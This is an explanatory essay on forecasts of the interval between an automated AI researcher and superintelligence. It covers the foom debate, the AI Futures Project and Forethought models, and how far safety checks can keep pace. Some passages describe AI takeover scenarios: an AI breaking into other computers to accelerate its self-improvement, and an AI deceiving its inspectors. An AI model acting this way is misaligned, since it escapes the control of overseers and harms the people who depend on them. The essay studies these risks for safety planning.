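# From the first AI that runs its own research to superintelligence: how long it may take, and whether safety checks can keep up

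## What is being timed, and why small differences matter

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that can do all of AI research without people, from choosing questions to running and interpreting experiments. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Estimates of the calendar time from the first to the second (the interval) range from days to decades. Forecasters disagree partly about how research works, such as whether good ideas run out faster than AI gets better at finding them. Their estimates also differ simply because they measure from different starting points to different end points.

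### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". But his argument starts with a machine that already outclasses everyone, which is roughly where the interval ends. It is therefore no reason to think an AI merely as good as a competent human researcher would get that far quickly, or at all.

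In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers filled in the missing step. He used "AI" for a system of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one far beyond that. The step from AI to AI+ rests on an "extendible method", a way of making intelligent systems that its users can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Human reproduction makes human-level minds but isn't extendible, because parents can't easily improve the process. A training procedure that produces better systems when given more computing power or better algorithms does seem extendible. If people reach AI by such a method, they can improve the method to get AI+, which will be better than they are at improving it further. Chalmers allowed that something might interrupt this sequence, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. The argument depends heavily on the method being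 easy to improve, and it gives a reason to expect intelligence to increase but no estimate of how fast.

Speed was Nick Bostrom's subject. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom, also a philosopher, wrote it as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much effort a given gain requires. Once the AI itself supplies most of the effort, optimization power grows as the AI gets smarter, and the speed of the takeoff depends on how fast recalcitrance grows. Bostrom sorted the possible takeoffs into slow ones (decades or centuries), moderate ones (months or years) and fast ones (minutes, hours or days). Neither quantity has a unit, so nobody can calculate a takeoff from their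 ratio as it stands. Later models are mostly attempts to supply the units.

### The two ends, and the milestones between them

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, contains the most carefully specified milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. People would still decide which experiments to run.

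The Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR, takes over that job too. It adds research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right lessons from them. A company with a SAR would rather rely on its automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. To meet the formal definition, a system placed in a present-day AI company with 1% of the company's computing power must match the research taste of a staff whose members are all as skilled as the company's best researcher. SAR is the scheme's closest match to an automated AI researcher, so it is the natural point to start timing from.

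The next stage after SAR is a Superintelligent AI Researcher. Its lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher. The group measures these leads in standard deviations, so if the best human is three standard deviations above the median, this AI is nine above it.

The tests so far concern only AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, matches or beats the best human specialists in practically every kind of intellectual work. To qualify, it must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, though it need not do them all at once. Unlike a SAR, which might be hopeless at contract law or at reading an X-ray, a TED-AI must be good at both. Superintelligence applies the doubled gap to virtually every cognitive task, so it must be twice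 as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. The group describes its translation from research skill to general skill as very rough, which is a real weakness because the interval starts on the research scale and ends on the general one.

People who agree about how AI will develop can still give different lengths for the interval if they choose different start or end points. *Takeoff Forecast*, by two of the project's forecasters (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and gives median dates for three later milestones: July 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), November 2027 for the superintelligent AI researcher, and April 2028 for superintelligence. On these dates, superintelligence arrives thirteen months after the coder and nine months after SAR. If the interval instead runs from SAR to the superintelligent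 AI researcher, it is four months.

Forecasters also change what their labels mean. In that April 2025 forecast, a SAR had to do the best human researcher's job 30 times faster, and the company had to be able to run 30 times as many copies as it had human researchers. By December the group had dropped both requirements. The later SAR is therefore easier to reach, so a period measured from it starts earlier. Estimates of the time "from SAR to superintelligence" would differ between the two versions even if the forecasters had not changed their minds about anything.

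Forecasts also depend on conditions, which are easily lost when someone quotes the number. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed no growth in the computing power used for training, while the December model lets it grow. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The update acknowledges that the group had been unclear about this before, and that some members' assumptions had differed from what their documentation implied. It also uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term with many meanings) to mean TED-AI, so a forecast of "AGI to superintelligence" that uses this definition leaves out everything between SAR and TED-AI.

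Forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median answer was 2047 for the year when unaided machines outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for the year when all human occupations become fully automatable. A machine that can do every task better than a person can presumably do every job, so most of that 69-year gap looks like an effect of the wording.

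### When it starts and how long it lasts

The date of the first automated AI researcher is separate from how long it then takes to reach superintelligence. It is consistent to expect the researcher in 2045 and superintelligence a month later, or the researcher next year and superintelligence thirty years after that.

The two may still be correlated, but forecasters disagree on the direction. In the AI Futures Project's December model, an early start goes with a short interval. About 17% of all its simulations have a feedback loop at least as aggressive as the one in the group's earlier forecast, compared with about 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. This is weak evidence on its own, because the group built some of the correlation in by hand. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives an independent reason for the same conclusion,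 which is that the sooner automation comes, the less of the available improvement human researchers will have used up. Kokotajlo suspects the opposite might hold, because if automation comes late, companies will have accumulated vast numbers of chips for the first automated researchers to use.

### The software feedback loop

AI could speed up its own development by designing better chips, but manufacturing them takes a long time. It could also improve algorithms and training data, which a company can use on the chips it already owns. In this software feedback loop, the improvements produce better AI, which then improves algorithms and data faster. Most arguments for a short interval therefore depend on software improvements.

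Ideas tend to get harder to find, which works against the loop. Forethought shows how with a toy model that measures progress in papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and if that pattern continues, every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up when the work per doubling grows by less than a factor of two each time and slows down when it grows by more.

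Returns to research, r, measure how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Forethought also counts a gain in capability as a doubling of quality if it raises the AI's total cognitive output as much as doubling its efficiency would.

The effect of r on speed takes a few lines to derive. Write E for all the research input so far and S for software quality. By the definition of r, S is proportional to E^r, so to double S, researchers must multiply E by 2^(1/r). That means a doubling of all past input at r = 1, a quadrupling at r = 0.5, and an increase of about 41% at r = 2. Each new doubling of S therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much fresh input as the last one did. Meanwhile the workforce has doubled, because on a fixed stock of chips, software twice as good supplies twice as much research labour. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives

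2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

and each doubling takes that many times as long as the one before it. If the first doubling takes two months, the results are as follows.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | under 3 days | 6.6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 3 weeks | 12.6 months |
| 1 | 1 | 2 months | 20 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 9.5 months | about 4 years |
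| 0.5 | 2 | about 85 years | about 170 years |

Ten doublings multiply software quality by about a thousand. Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the time for ten doublings from four years to one, yet that difference in r would be hard to detect in any data on research productivity. Forethought's best guess is that r is between about 0.5 and 2 with fixed hardware, so the top and bottom rows are both plausible.

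How much r matters depends on how many doublings separate a SAR from superintelligence, which nobody knows. Over just three doublings, the totals are 4.4 months at r = 2, 6 months at r = 1 and 14 months at r = 0.5, so even a large error in r within this range would shift the forecast by less than 10 months. The milestones measure skill, while r measures something closer to quantity of labour. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that models of this kind describe a labour explosion, and that a model of rising intelligence is still missing. The paper treats these models as a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming smarter.

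Progress can still be fast in the first year when r is below 1. In Forethought's example, the first doubling takes one month and r = 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software improves roughly thirtyfold in a little under a year. The value of r must fall to zero as software approaches whatever limit physics sets for a given stock of chips, so even if r starts above 1, it must eventually drop below 1.

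The derivation also assumes that researchers working in parallel never get in each other's way, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". At r = 2, if doubling the workforce raised research input per month by only 41%, each doubling would take as long as the last rather than less time.

Then there is the time it takes to go round the loop. At r = 2 the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 6.8 months, which no one expects to happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* locates the trouble in the "generation time", the physical time one turn of the loop takes, including the training of the next system. Growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, however large the gain from each turn. For the table's top row to hold, either a whole turn must eventually fit into a few days, or each longer turn must bring many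 doublings at once. The AI Futures Project left retraining time out of its model until 2026; adding it reduced the chance of very fast takeoffs. (Readers who go to the *Dynamics* paper should know that its r is a different quantity, the exponent in a growth equation. With no penalty for parallel work it equals 2 − 1/r in the notation used above, so both versions have their threshold at 1 and agree nowhere else.)

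Forecasters can use the same model and definitions and still reach very different forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree mainly about how quickly AI's research taste improves. Kokotajlo's median for this setting was 3.0, and Lifland's was 2.1. According to a comment from the AI Futures Project, changing only this setting in Kokotajlo's version to Lifland's value lengthens the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

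### Pace, and what it means for checking

A pace multiplier is how many times faster AI progress runs than at a stated earlier rate. At a multiplier of 5, one week brings as much progress as five weeks did before. The term covers all causes of the speed-up, including bigger budgets and more chips, unless it comes with the words "from AI alone". Kokotajlo and Lifland use the narrower meaning. They compare a company that uses AI to improve its algorithms with the same company without that help, and assume that neither gets much extra computing power.

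Speeding up one part of the work speeds up the whole by much less. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would write experiment code about 100 times faster but make overall progress in algorithms only about 5 times faster, because the experiments still have to run and people still have to decide what to try next. So a company's engineers could code ten times faster, as it reports, while its pace multiplier is not much above 1.

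A safety check is any test, audit, review or safety argument meant to establish that a model is safe enough before anyone uses it or builds on it. Checks take calendar time, so at a pace multiplier of 10, a six-week check spans as much progress as sixty weeks did at the old rate. The length of the interval also limits how many checks can be done one after another before superintelligence arrives. If reaching it took only ten doublings, there would be time for four six-week checks at r = 2 and fourteen at r = 1.

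## The view that it takes days or weeks

The shortest estimates of the interval come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether a self-improving AI would suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that one AI could grow from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in roughly a week. Hanson guessed that this would require about sixty doublings of its abilities.

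Yudkowsky rejected that summary. He expected it to take some years to bring the AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by a factor of a hundred to a million, enough to invent molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom). He also wrote that a foom lasting two years would support his argument just as well as one lasting a week. He expected speed because computers work on a different timescale from people. A 2 GHz processor core performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century, and he saw no reason why a process running at that speed should happen to take as long as human affairs do. This reasoning holds only if AI research is limited by the speed of thinking rather than by the wait for experiments.

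*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) was even less specific, putting the time to superintelligence at "months or years, or days or seconds". Yudkowsky was also measuring from a point before the first automated AI researcher. He thought the AI would probably take off well before it could write its own textbook on AI, so an automated AI researcher would appear partway through the takeoff.

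### Human ability as a narrow band

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), a recent statement of this view, argues that nothing about human-level ability would make AI stop there. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains, but developers can give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Programs that play the board game Go went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest in about a year.

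In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky draws evidence from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, *Homo erectus* should have taken far longer to evolve into *Homo sapiens* than *Australopithecus* took to evolve into *Homo erectus*, but it did not take ten times as long. He also points to brain size. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had stopped bringing much benefit, each improvement in the brain's wiring would have led to a smaller brain that used less energy. Instead, the human brain grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

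This is some evidence against a barrier just above the human level, but it doesn't show how fast a machine would improve. Yudkowsky acknowledged that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, which could have hidden rising difficulty. He also considered the possibility that much of the human advantage comes from language, which lets people pass on what they learn. A species gets that gain only once. Hanson objected that people can know the human mind has flaws without knowing how to build a better one, just as a person can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

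*The Problem* goes further, claiming that once AI can do a task at all, it vastly outstrips humans immediately or very soon afterwards. A critic on LessWrong pointed out that this was false for chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, among other things. Chess programs entered human tournaments in 1967 and took another thirty years to beat the world champion. A defender conceded that the claim was hyperbole and suggested a weaker version, that AI usually outcompetes people within a handful of years of becoming competitive with professionals. That seems much closer to the truth, but a handful of years is much longer than the days or weeks this view predicts.

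### A few large insights

Yudkowsky thought a few ideas account for most of the difference between a mediocre AI and a brilliant one, which would make a short interval more plausible. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, which might mean that a few late changes turned a fairly good brain design into an extraordinary one. He called this only a light suggestion, because the two species split long enough ago for many small adaptations to add up.

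Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and email. If a few insights were enough for runaway improvement, Engelbart had them years before almost anyone else. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he reads the research on innovation as showing that most innovation consists of many small advances, with an occasional bigger one.

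Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak because better tools helped the team, but its members still had the same brains. An AI that improved its own thinking would use a better mind to make the next improvement. This is a fair distinction, but it makes the argument depend on self-improvement rather than insight.

They also disagreed about whether improvements would spread. Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that AI programs differed so much that one could hardly ever use what another had learned, so he expected a single system to keep its gains and pull ahead. Hanson expected designs to become more alike and developers to trade improvements. By 2013 the success of open-source chess programs had moved Yudkowsky somewhat towards Hanson's position. Later developments have also supported Hanson on this point, as leading companies now train broadly similar systems by broadly similar methods.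 But sharing mainly affects whether one project gets far ahead of the others. An entire industry could still move quickly from the first AI that runs its own research to superintelligence.

### Chips that are already running

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to explain why the delay between gains matters as much as their size. In Enrico Fermi's 1942 Chicago pile, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to reach 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offered this as an illustration, not as evidence about AI.

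An AI can gain quickly from better code and rented processors, while new chip factories take longer to help. Yudkowsky compared an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1% in an hour. If the AI can keep reinvesting at the hourly rate, it ends the year with more than 6,000 times what it started with. So it has good reason to exhaust the software improvements before it waits for new hardware.

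The 2008 posts describe an AI on a thousand processors whose planned improvements to itself would take fifty years. It then rents or breaks into a huge number of other computers. Even if ten thousand times the computing power makes it only ten times faster, the improvements take five years instead of fifty, and it also has the extra computers for every later improvement.

That example assumes a small project with access to vast unused hardware. The companies most likely to build an automated AI researcher already train their models on some of the largest clusters, and they have nothing close to a ten-thousandfold reserve. A much better algorithm could still use all those chips as soon as someone found it, so the hardware argument depends on the argument about insights.

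### An AI that rewrites its own methods

Human knowledge has grown roughly exponentially while human brains have stayed the same. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the researcher improved along with the research. A researcher of fixed ability who makes progress at a constant rate m has made total progress y = mt after time t. If the rate instead rises in proportion to the progress so far, then dy/dt = my, and y grows exponentially, as e^(mt). Adding this feedback to a process that is already exponential should make it grow faster than exponentially. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to fizzle out or to accelerate abruptly ("foom"), because steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

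Hanson found this mathematics unpersuasive. He wrote that dozens of factors usually change at once and many speed each other up, yet the total normally grows only exponentially. Anyone who picks two of these factors and leaves out diminishing returns can get a curve that runs to infinity.

The returns to research, r, give a way to test both positions. Yudkowsky was right that perfectly steady doubling needs r to be exactly 1. But if r is near 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes two months, ten doublings take a year or more, far longer than a one-week foom.

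Even an enormous r wouldn't be enough, because in that model each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before. Ten doublings therefore take at least about twice as long as the first. If the first takes two months, all ten take at least about four months. Ten doublings would fit into a week only if the first took about three and a half days or less.

Whether software could double in three and a half days depends partly on whether an AI can improve without a new training run. Yudkowsky pictured an AI rewriting its own source code, which it could do without waiting for anything. Today's models are mostly enormous collections of numbers adjusted by a training process, and developers usually need a new training run to get a much better model. *The Problem* stresses that developers grow these systems instead of designing them, and that engineers can't explain why a model makes a given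 choice. A sufficiently capable AI might learn to edit those numbers directly, and it could also improve the software around the model without retraining. But if large gains still require training runs that last weeks, reaching superintelligence can't take only days unless a single run covers the whole distance.

### Would a weaker version come first?

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known argument against a sudden jump. He reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world already changing very quickly, with only a small lead over the AIs just before it.

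Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. Hanson, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, puts the current doubling time at fifteen years, or just under 5% a year, so even a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition would be very fast by historical standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance.

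The argument that a weaker version comes first is convincing, but it doesn't show how long the weaker version will be around. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but is still very steep. In the researcher Tom Davidson's model, which that essay discusses, AI goes from 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

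Christiano's economic test is also a poor guide to the length of the interval. If AI short of an automated researcher doubled world output in four years, the takeoff would count as slow even if the interval then lasted only a week. A takeoff with a two-year interval could count as fast, because a company could use automated researchers privately and reach superintelligence before the world economy had changed much.

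### The record since 2023, and a newer version of the view

AI development since 2023 has looked more like Hanson's and Christiano's picture than the 2008 one. Weaker general-purpose models came before stronger ones, and the best systems took large companies and vast amounts of computing power to build. But the record supports MIRI in that AI hasn't stopped at the level of human professionals in the fields where it has caught up with them, and companies do use AI to speed up AI research. None of this settles how long the interval will be, because nobody has yet watched an automated AI researcher at work. Steady progress under human researchers doesn't mean that progress must stay steady after AI replaces them.

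Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends a sharp takeoff on different grounds in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He grants that most of his colleagues regard this old scenario as extraordinarily unlikely or already falsified. But he expects superintelligence to come from a learning algorithm not yet discovered, closer to the one in the human brain, rather than from large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. The new algorithm could be trained to human level on something like a single gaming chip. Going from a seemingly unimportant version to superintelligence might then take between zero and thirty person-years of research, even if the AI doesn't improve itself. By his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

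Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. One design, simple enough to fit in a fairly small genome, learned to farm, do science and build rockets. This shows that such an algorithm exists, but not that the first working version anyone finds will be nearly as good as the finished one, as a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected. The commenter expected that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone with a much bigger cluster would use a cruder version to automate large parts of AI research.

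Byrnes expects language models to be just another helpful tool in the search for this algorithm. But if they find it themselves, a fairly gradual period of automated research could end in a sudden jump.

### Checks before the interval begins

If the interval lasts a week, a six-week safety check that starts on the first day finishes five weeks too late. Developers would have to do all the checking beforehand, on weaker systems, and rely on the results holding for a far stronger one. MIRI calls this having to succeed on the "first critical try", because developers normally fix AI by letting it fail and trying again, but here a failure could kill everyone.

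Developers would also have to know when a foom might start, so they could run their checks before it. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2013 paper that an AI less capable than a human computer scientist might start one if it could test enough changes to itself. He thought any particular advance was unlikely to do so, but he couldn't rule out that the next advance would. On that view, a developer can't wait until an AI is certified as an automated AI researcher to run the final checks, and has to treat each substantial advance as one that could start a foom.

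MIRI doubts that any check would be good enough. It wants governments to build an "off switch" for advanced AI by tracking the chips and confining the work to a limited number of monitored sites. That could work while training takes huge data centres. If Byrnes is right about gaming chips, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence, and governments probably couldn't track them all.

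Some defenders of *The Problem* now say that its conclusion doesn't depend on a short interval. One compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, what the city learned when it was a harmless baby has to work the first time it can burn the city down. A critic replied that a change of conditions doesn't by itself make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The defender answered with an example in which two dozen things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one. Even if people observed half of them early and foresaw half of the rest, they would still miss six.

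The critic's reply is logically sound, but a machine shipped to Australia isn't trying to deceive its inspectors, and an AI might be. Time still matters. One estimate, from another comment in the discussion, is that an AI takeover would be about a third as likely if near-human AIs were around for three years before superintelligence. That figure is a personal judgement, but three years, unlike a week, would give developers a chance to find some of those six surprises while they could still correct them.

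## The view that it takes months to about two years

Most numerical models of the interval give a central estimate between a few months and a few years. They treat progress as a series of improvements that each require research effort, so even a very capable AI must do a lot of work before it reaches superintelligence. The AI Futures Project built two of the best-known models, and Forethought published a third.

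### Years of human work, divided by the speedup from AI

In their April 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined a company that has just built a superhuman coder but isn't allowed to use it, hire more researchers or train with more computing power. They estimated how long the company's people would need to get from each milestone to the next, then divided that time by how many times faster they estimated the work would go with AI doing it.

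| Step | People alone: median (80% range) | Speedup from AI, start to end of step | Time with AI: median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years (1.5 to 10), plus a 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

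In the middle row, nineteen years of work would take nine months at a constant speedup of 25, and four weeks at 250. The model lets the speedup climb from one to the other. If it climbs by the same percentage for each bit of progress, the time needed is

19 × (1/25 − 1/250) ÷ ln(250/25) ≈ 0.3 years

and the same formula gives 0.16 years for the bottom row.

The medians for the two steps after SAR add up to about five and a half months, but the forecast's median dates for SAR and superintelligence are nine months apart. The gap is longer because both steps have a long tail of slow outcomes, and a simulation takes much longer overall if either step is slow. The 80% range for the middle step runs from two weeks to 56 years, and the range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. Three forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a median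 of one year for the middle step, about three times the forecast's own median.

The nineteen years come from a calculation about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that it takes ten years of research, at the 2025 rate, to build an AI equal to the company's median researcher, and five more to reach a SAR. Total research then grows from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. By definition the next jump is twice as large, so total research must grow by that factor two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which adds nineteen years. If the first jump needed ten years of research instead of five, the second would need sixty, and with the same speedups the second jump would take eleven months instead of four. The five-year figure is a guess, and they gave it a range of 1 to 25 years.

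They reached the speedup of 25 for a SAR in more than one way. One calculation starts with a company whose researchers all work 30 times faster. Each researcher then has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought, which, judging from some informal polls, might cut their speed to 22% of what it would otherwise be, leaving a speedup of about 7. Having thirty times as many researchers multiplies that by 3, and making them all as good as the company's best multiplies it by 2.5. They then lowered the result to 26 because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. A second calculation used a survey of five current or former staff at leading AI companies, who had estimated the effect of a similar workforce, and gave 24.

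Both calculations include the same factor of 2.5, so their agreement is less surprising than Kokotajlo and Lifland found it. They based that factor on the answers of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A third method, which listed the possible gains and multiplied them, gave 417, but they set that result aside because it felt too high.

The starting speedup matters less than its growth. The last two steps add up to 114 years of human work, which would take about four and a half years if AI stayed at 25 times human speed. The forecast gets below one year because it assumes that AI research skill can rise far above the best human's and that each gain will keep speeding up the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland think an AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least a thousand times better than the top humans at choosing experiments. They argue that the best researchers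 at AI companies already do much better than the median ones, with no sign of the advantage levelling off at the top. But this argument extends a pattern among people far beyond the range where anyone has seen it.

If these speedups are right, a six-week safety check would mean forgoing the equivalent of about three years of human work on software when a SAR first arrives, and nearly 29 years by the time of the superintelligent AI researcher.

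### Coding, then research taste, then the explosion

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, which calculates the speedups from a set of equations instead of guessing one for each milestone. The model first estimates when AI will automate coding. It extrapolates AI's "time horizon", the length of coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans. It then adjusts the trend for the supply of chips and researchers and for the help AI gives along the way.

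How soon a SAR follows the Automated Coder depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's research taste is by then, and how quickly that taste improves. Coding matters less as waiting for chips takes up more of the time.

Once a SAR exists, the same equations describe research done without people. Ideas get harder to find, which slows the AI down, but its research taste improves, meaning it gets better at picking experiments and learns more from each one. If the gains in taste outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of research speed comes sooner than the last, even with no new chips and no further gains in coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

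With Lifland's settings, if research taste is the only thing improving, each doubling typically takes 20% longer than the one before, though doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In the April forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The difference comes mainly from the estimates of how quickly research taste improves. In April, the forecasters worked out the returns to research from their guess about how long people would take. In December, they looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on a variety of other measures. That's better evidence, although nobody knows whether research taste will follow the same pattern as those other skills.

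Computing power keeps growing in the December model, so an explosion that would have stalled on a fixed stock of chips can resume. As a result, the model gives fewer extremely slow and extremely fast takeoffs.

Lifland's forecast starts from the Automated Coder, one milestone before SAR. The model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the coder and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, and partly because a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Lifland's median time from coder to superintelligence is therefore between one and three years. Because a SAR can't arrive before the coder, the forecast implies at least a 30% chance that going from SAR to superintelligence takes under a year, and at least a 60% chance that it takes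 under three.

With Kokotajlo's settings, the model gives about one year from coder to superintelligence, and so less than a year from SAR. He too moved some probability from the slow end to the fast end. But he wrote that he trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates, because so few people have studied what happens after full automation.

By August 2026 the group had new dates from three forecasters. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. These are estimates of when the run-up ends, not of how long the interval lasts. The update also found that real progress was about 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the scenario that the April 2025 forecast accompanied. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the group shortened its timelines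 dramatically in November (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The dates have also drawn the most detailed outside criticism. It comes from Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In his February 2026 METR note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and found that changing just one could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less progress than the one before. Kwa suspected that the time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to determine the parameter's value.

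Kwa's alternative has 8 parameters and doesn't use time horizons. If AI has automated a fraction f of the work and does its share almost instantly, people have only 1 − f left to do, so the speedup is 1/(1 − f). Automating half the work makes research twice as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. With AI doing between a quarter and half of the work at the start of 2026, the model's median year for reaching 99% was 2032. Kwa concluded that the larger model's results were fairly robust despite its complexity.

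The AI Futures Project has since conceded most of the point about time horizons. In August it said that the method had "huge weaknesses" and added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and one based on AI revenue. For the programmer method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast and that the gain (the speedup minus one) doubled every five months. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 to reach the twentyfold speedup he associates with an Automated Coder. That would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. The group found that all three methods gave quite similar dates.

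That is a good reply on dates, but it doesn't help with the interval. Kwa's model leaves out research taste, so by Kwa's own description it predicts when a SAR arrives and not what happens next. The setting that matters most after that is how fast research taste improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about it, and agreement about when coding will be automated can't show which of them is right.

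### Several years of progress in one

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ask how many years of AI progress, at recent rates, software improvements could compress into one year. This question doesn't require an exact definition of superintelligence.

They start counting when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times faster. That multiplies research labour by 900. These systems only have to match the researchers they replace, so this point comes before a SAR, which has to match the best researchers. Computing power stays fixed from then on, and four numbers determine what happens.

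The first number is the initial speedup in software progress, for which they use a range of 2 to 32 and a median of 8. The speedup is far below 900 because the extra researchers have to share the same chips for their experiments. The median is also lower than the 10 to 28 that surveys of AI researchers implied.

They then put the returns to research, r, between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They think it's about 60% likely that r is above 1, in which case progress would keep speeding up after the initial jump, at least for a while.

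Davidson and Houlden also estimate how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, giving a range of 6 to 16 factors of ten. They estimate that about four of these would bring AI training to the efficiency of human learning, and the rest would come from doing better than people, for instance with better data. They say this part involves a fair amount of guesswork. In the model, r falls a little with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit.

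Finally, there is a penalty for parallel work, p. Doubling the labour multiplies the rate of research by 2^p, so p = 1 means no penalty and p = 0.5 means that twice the labour gives 41% more research. Each doubling of software then takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Their r already allows for the lost effort, so the dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is still 1. A p of 0.5 raises the ratio from 0.71 to 0.84 at r = 2 and lowers it from 2 to 1.41 at r = 0.5, so the penalty softens a slowdown as well as an acceleration.

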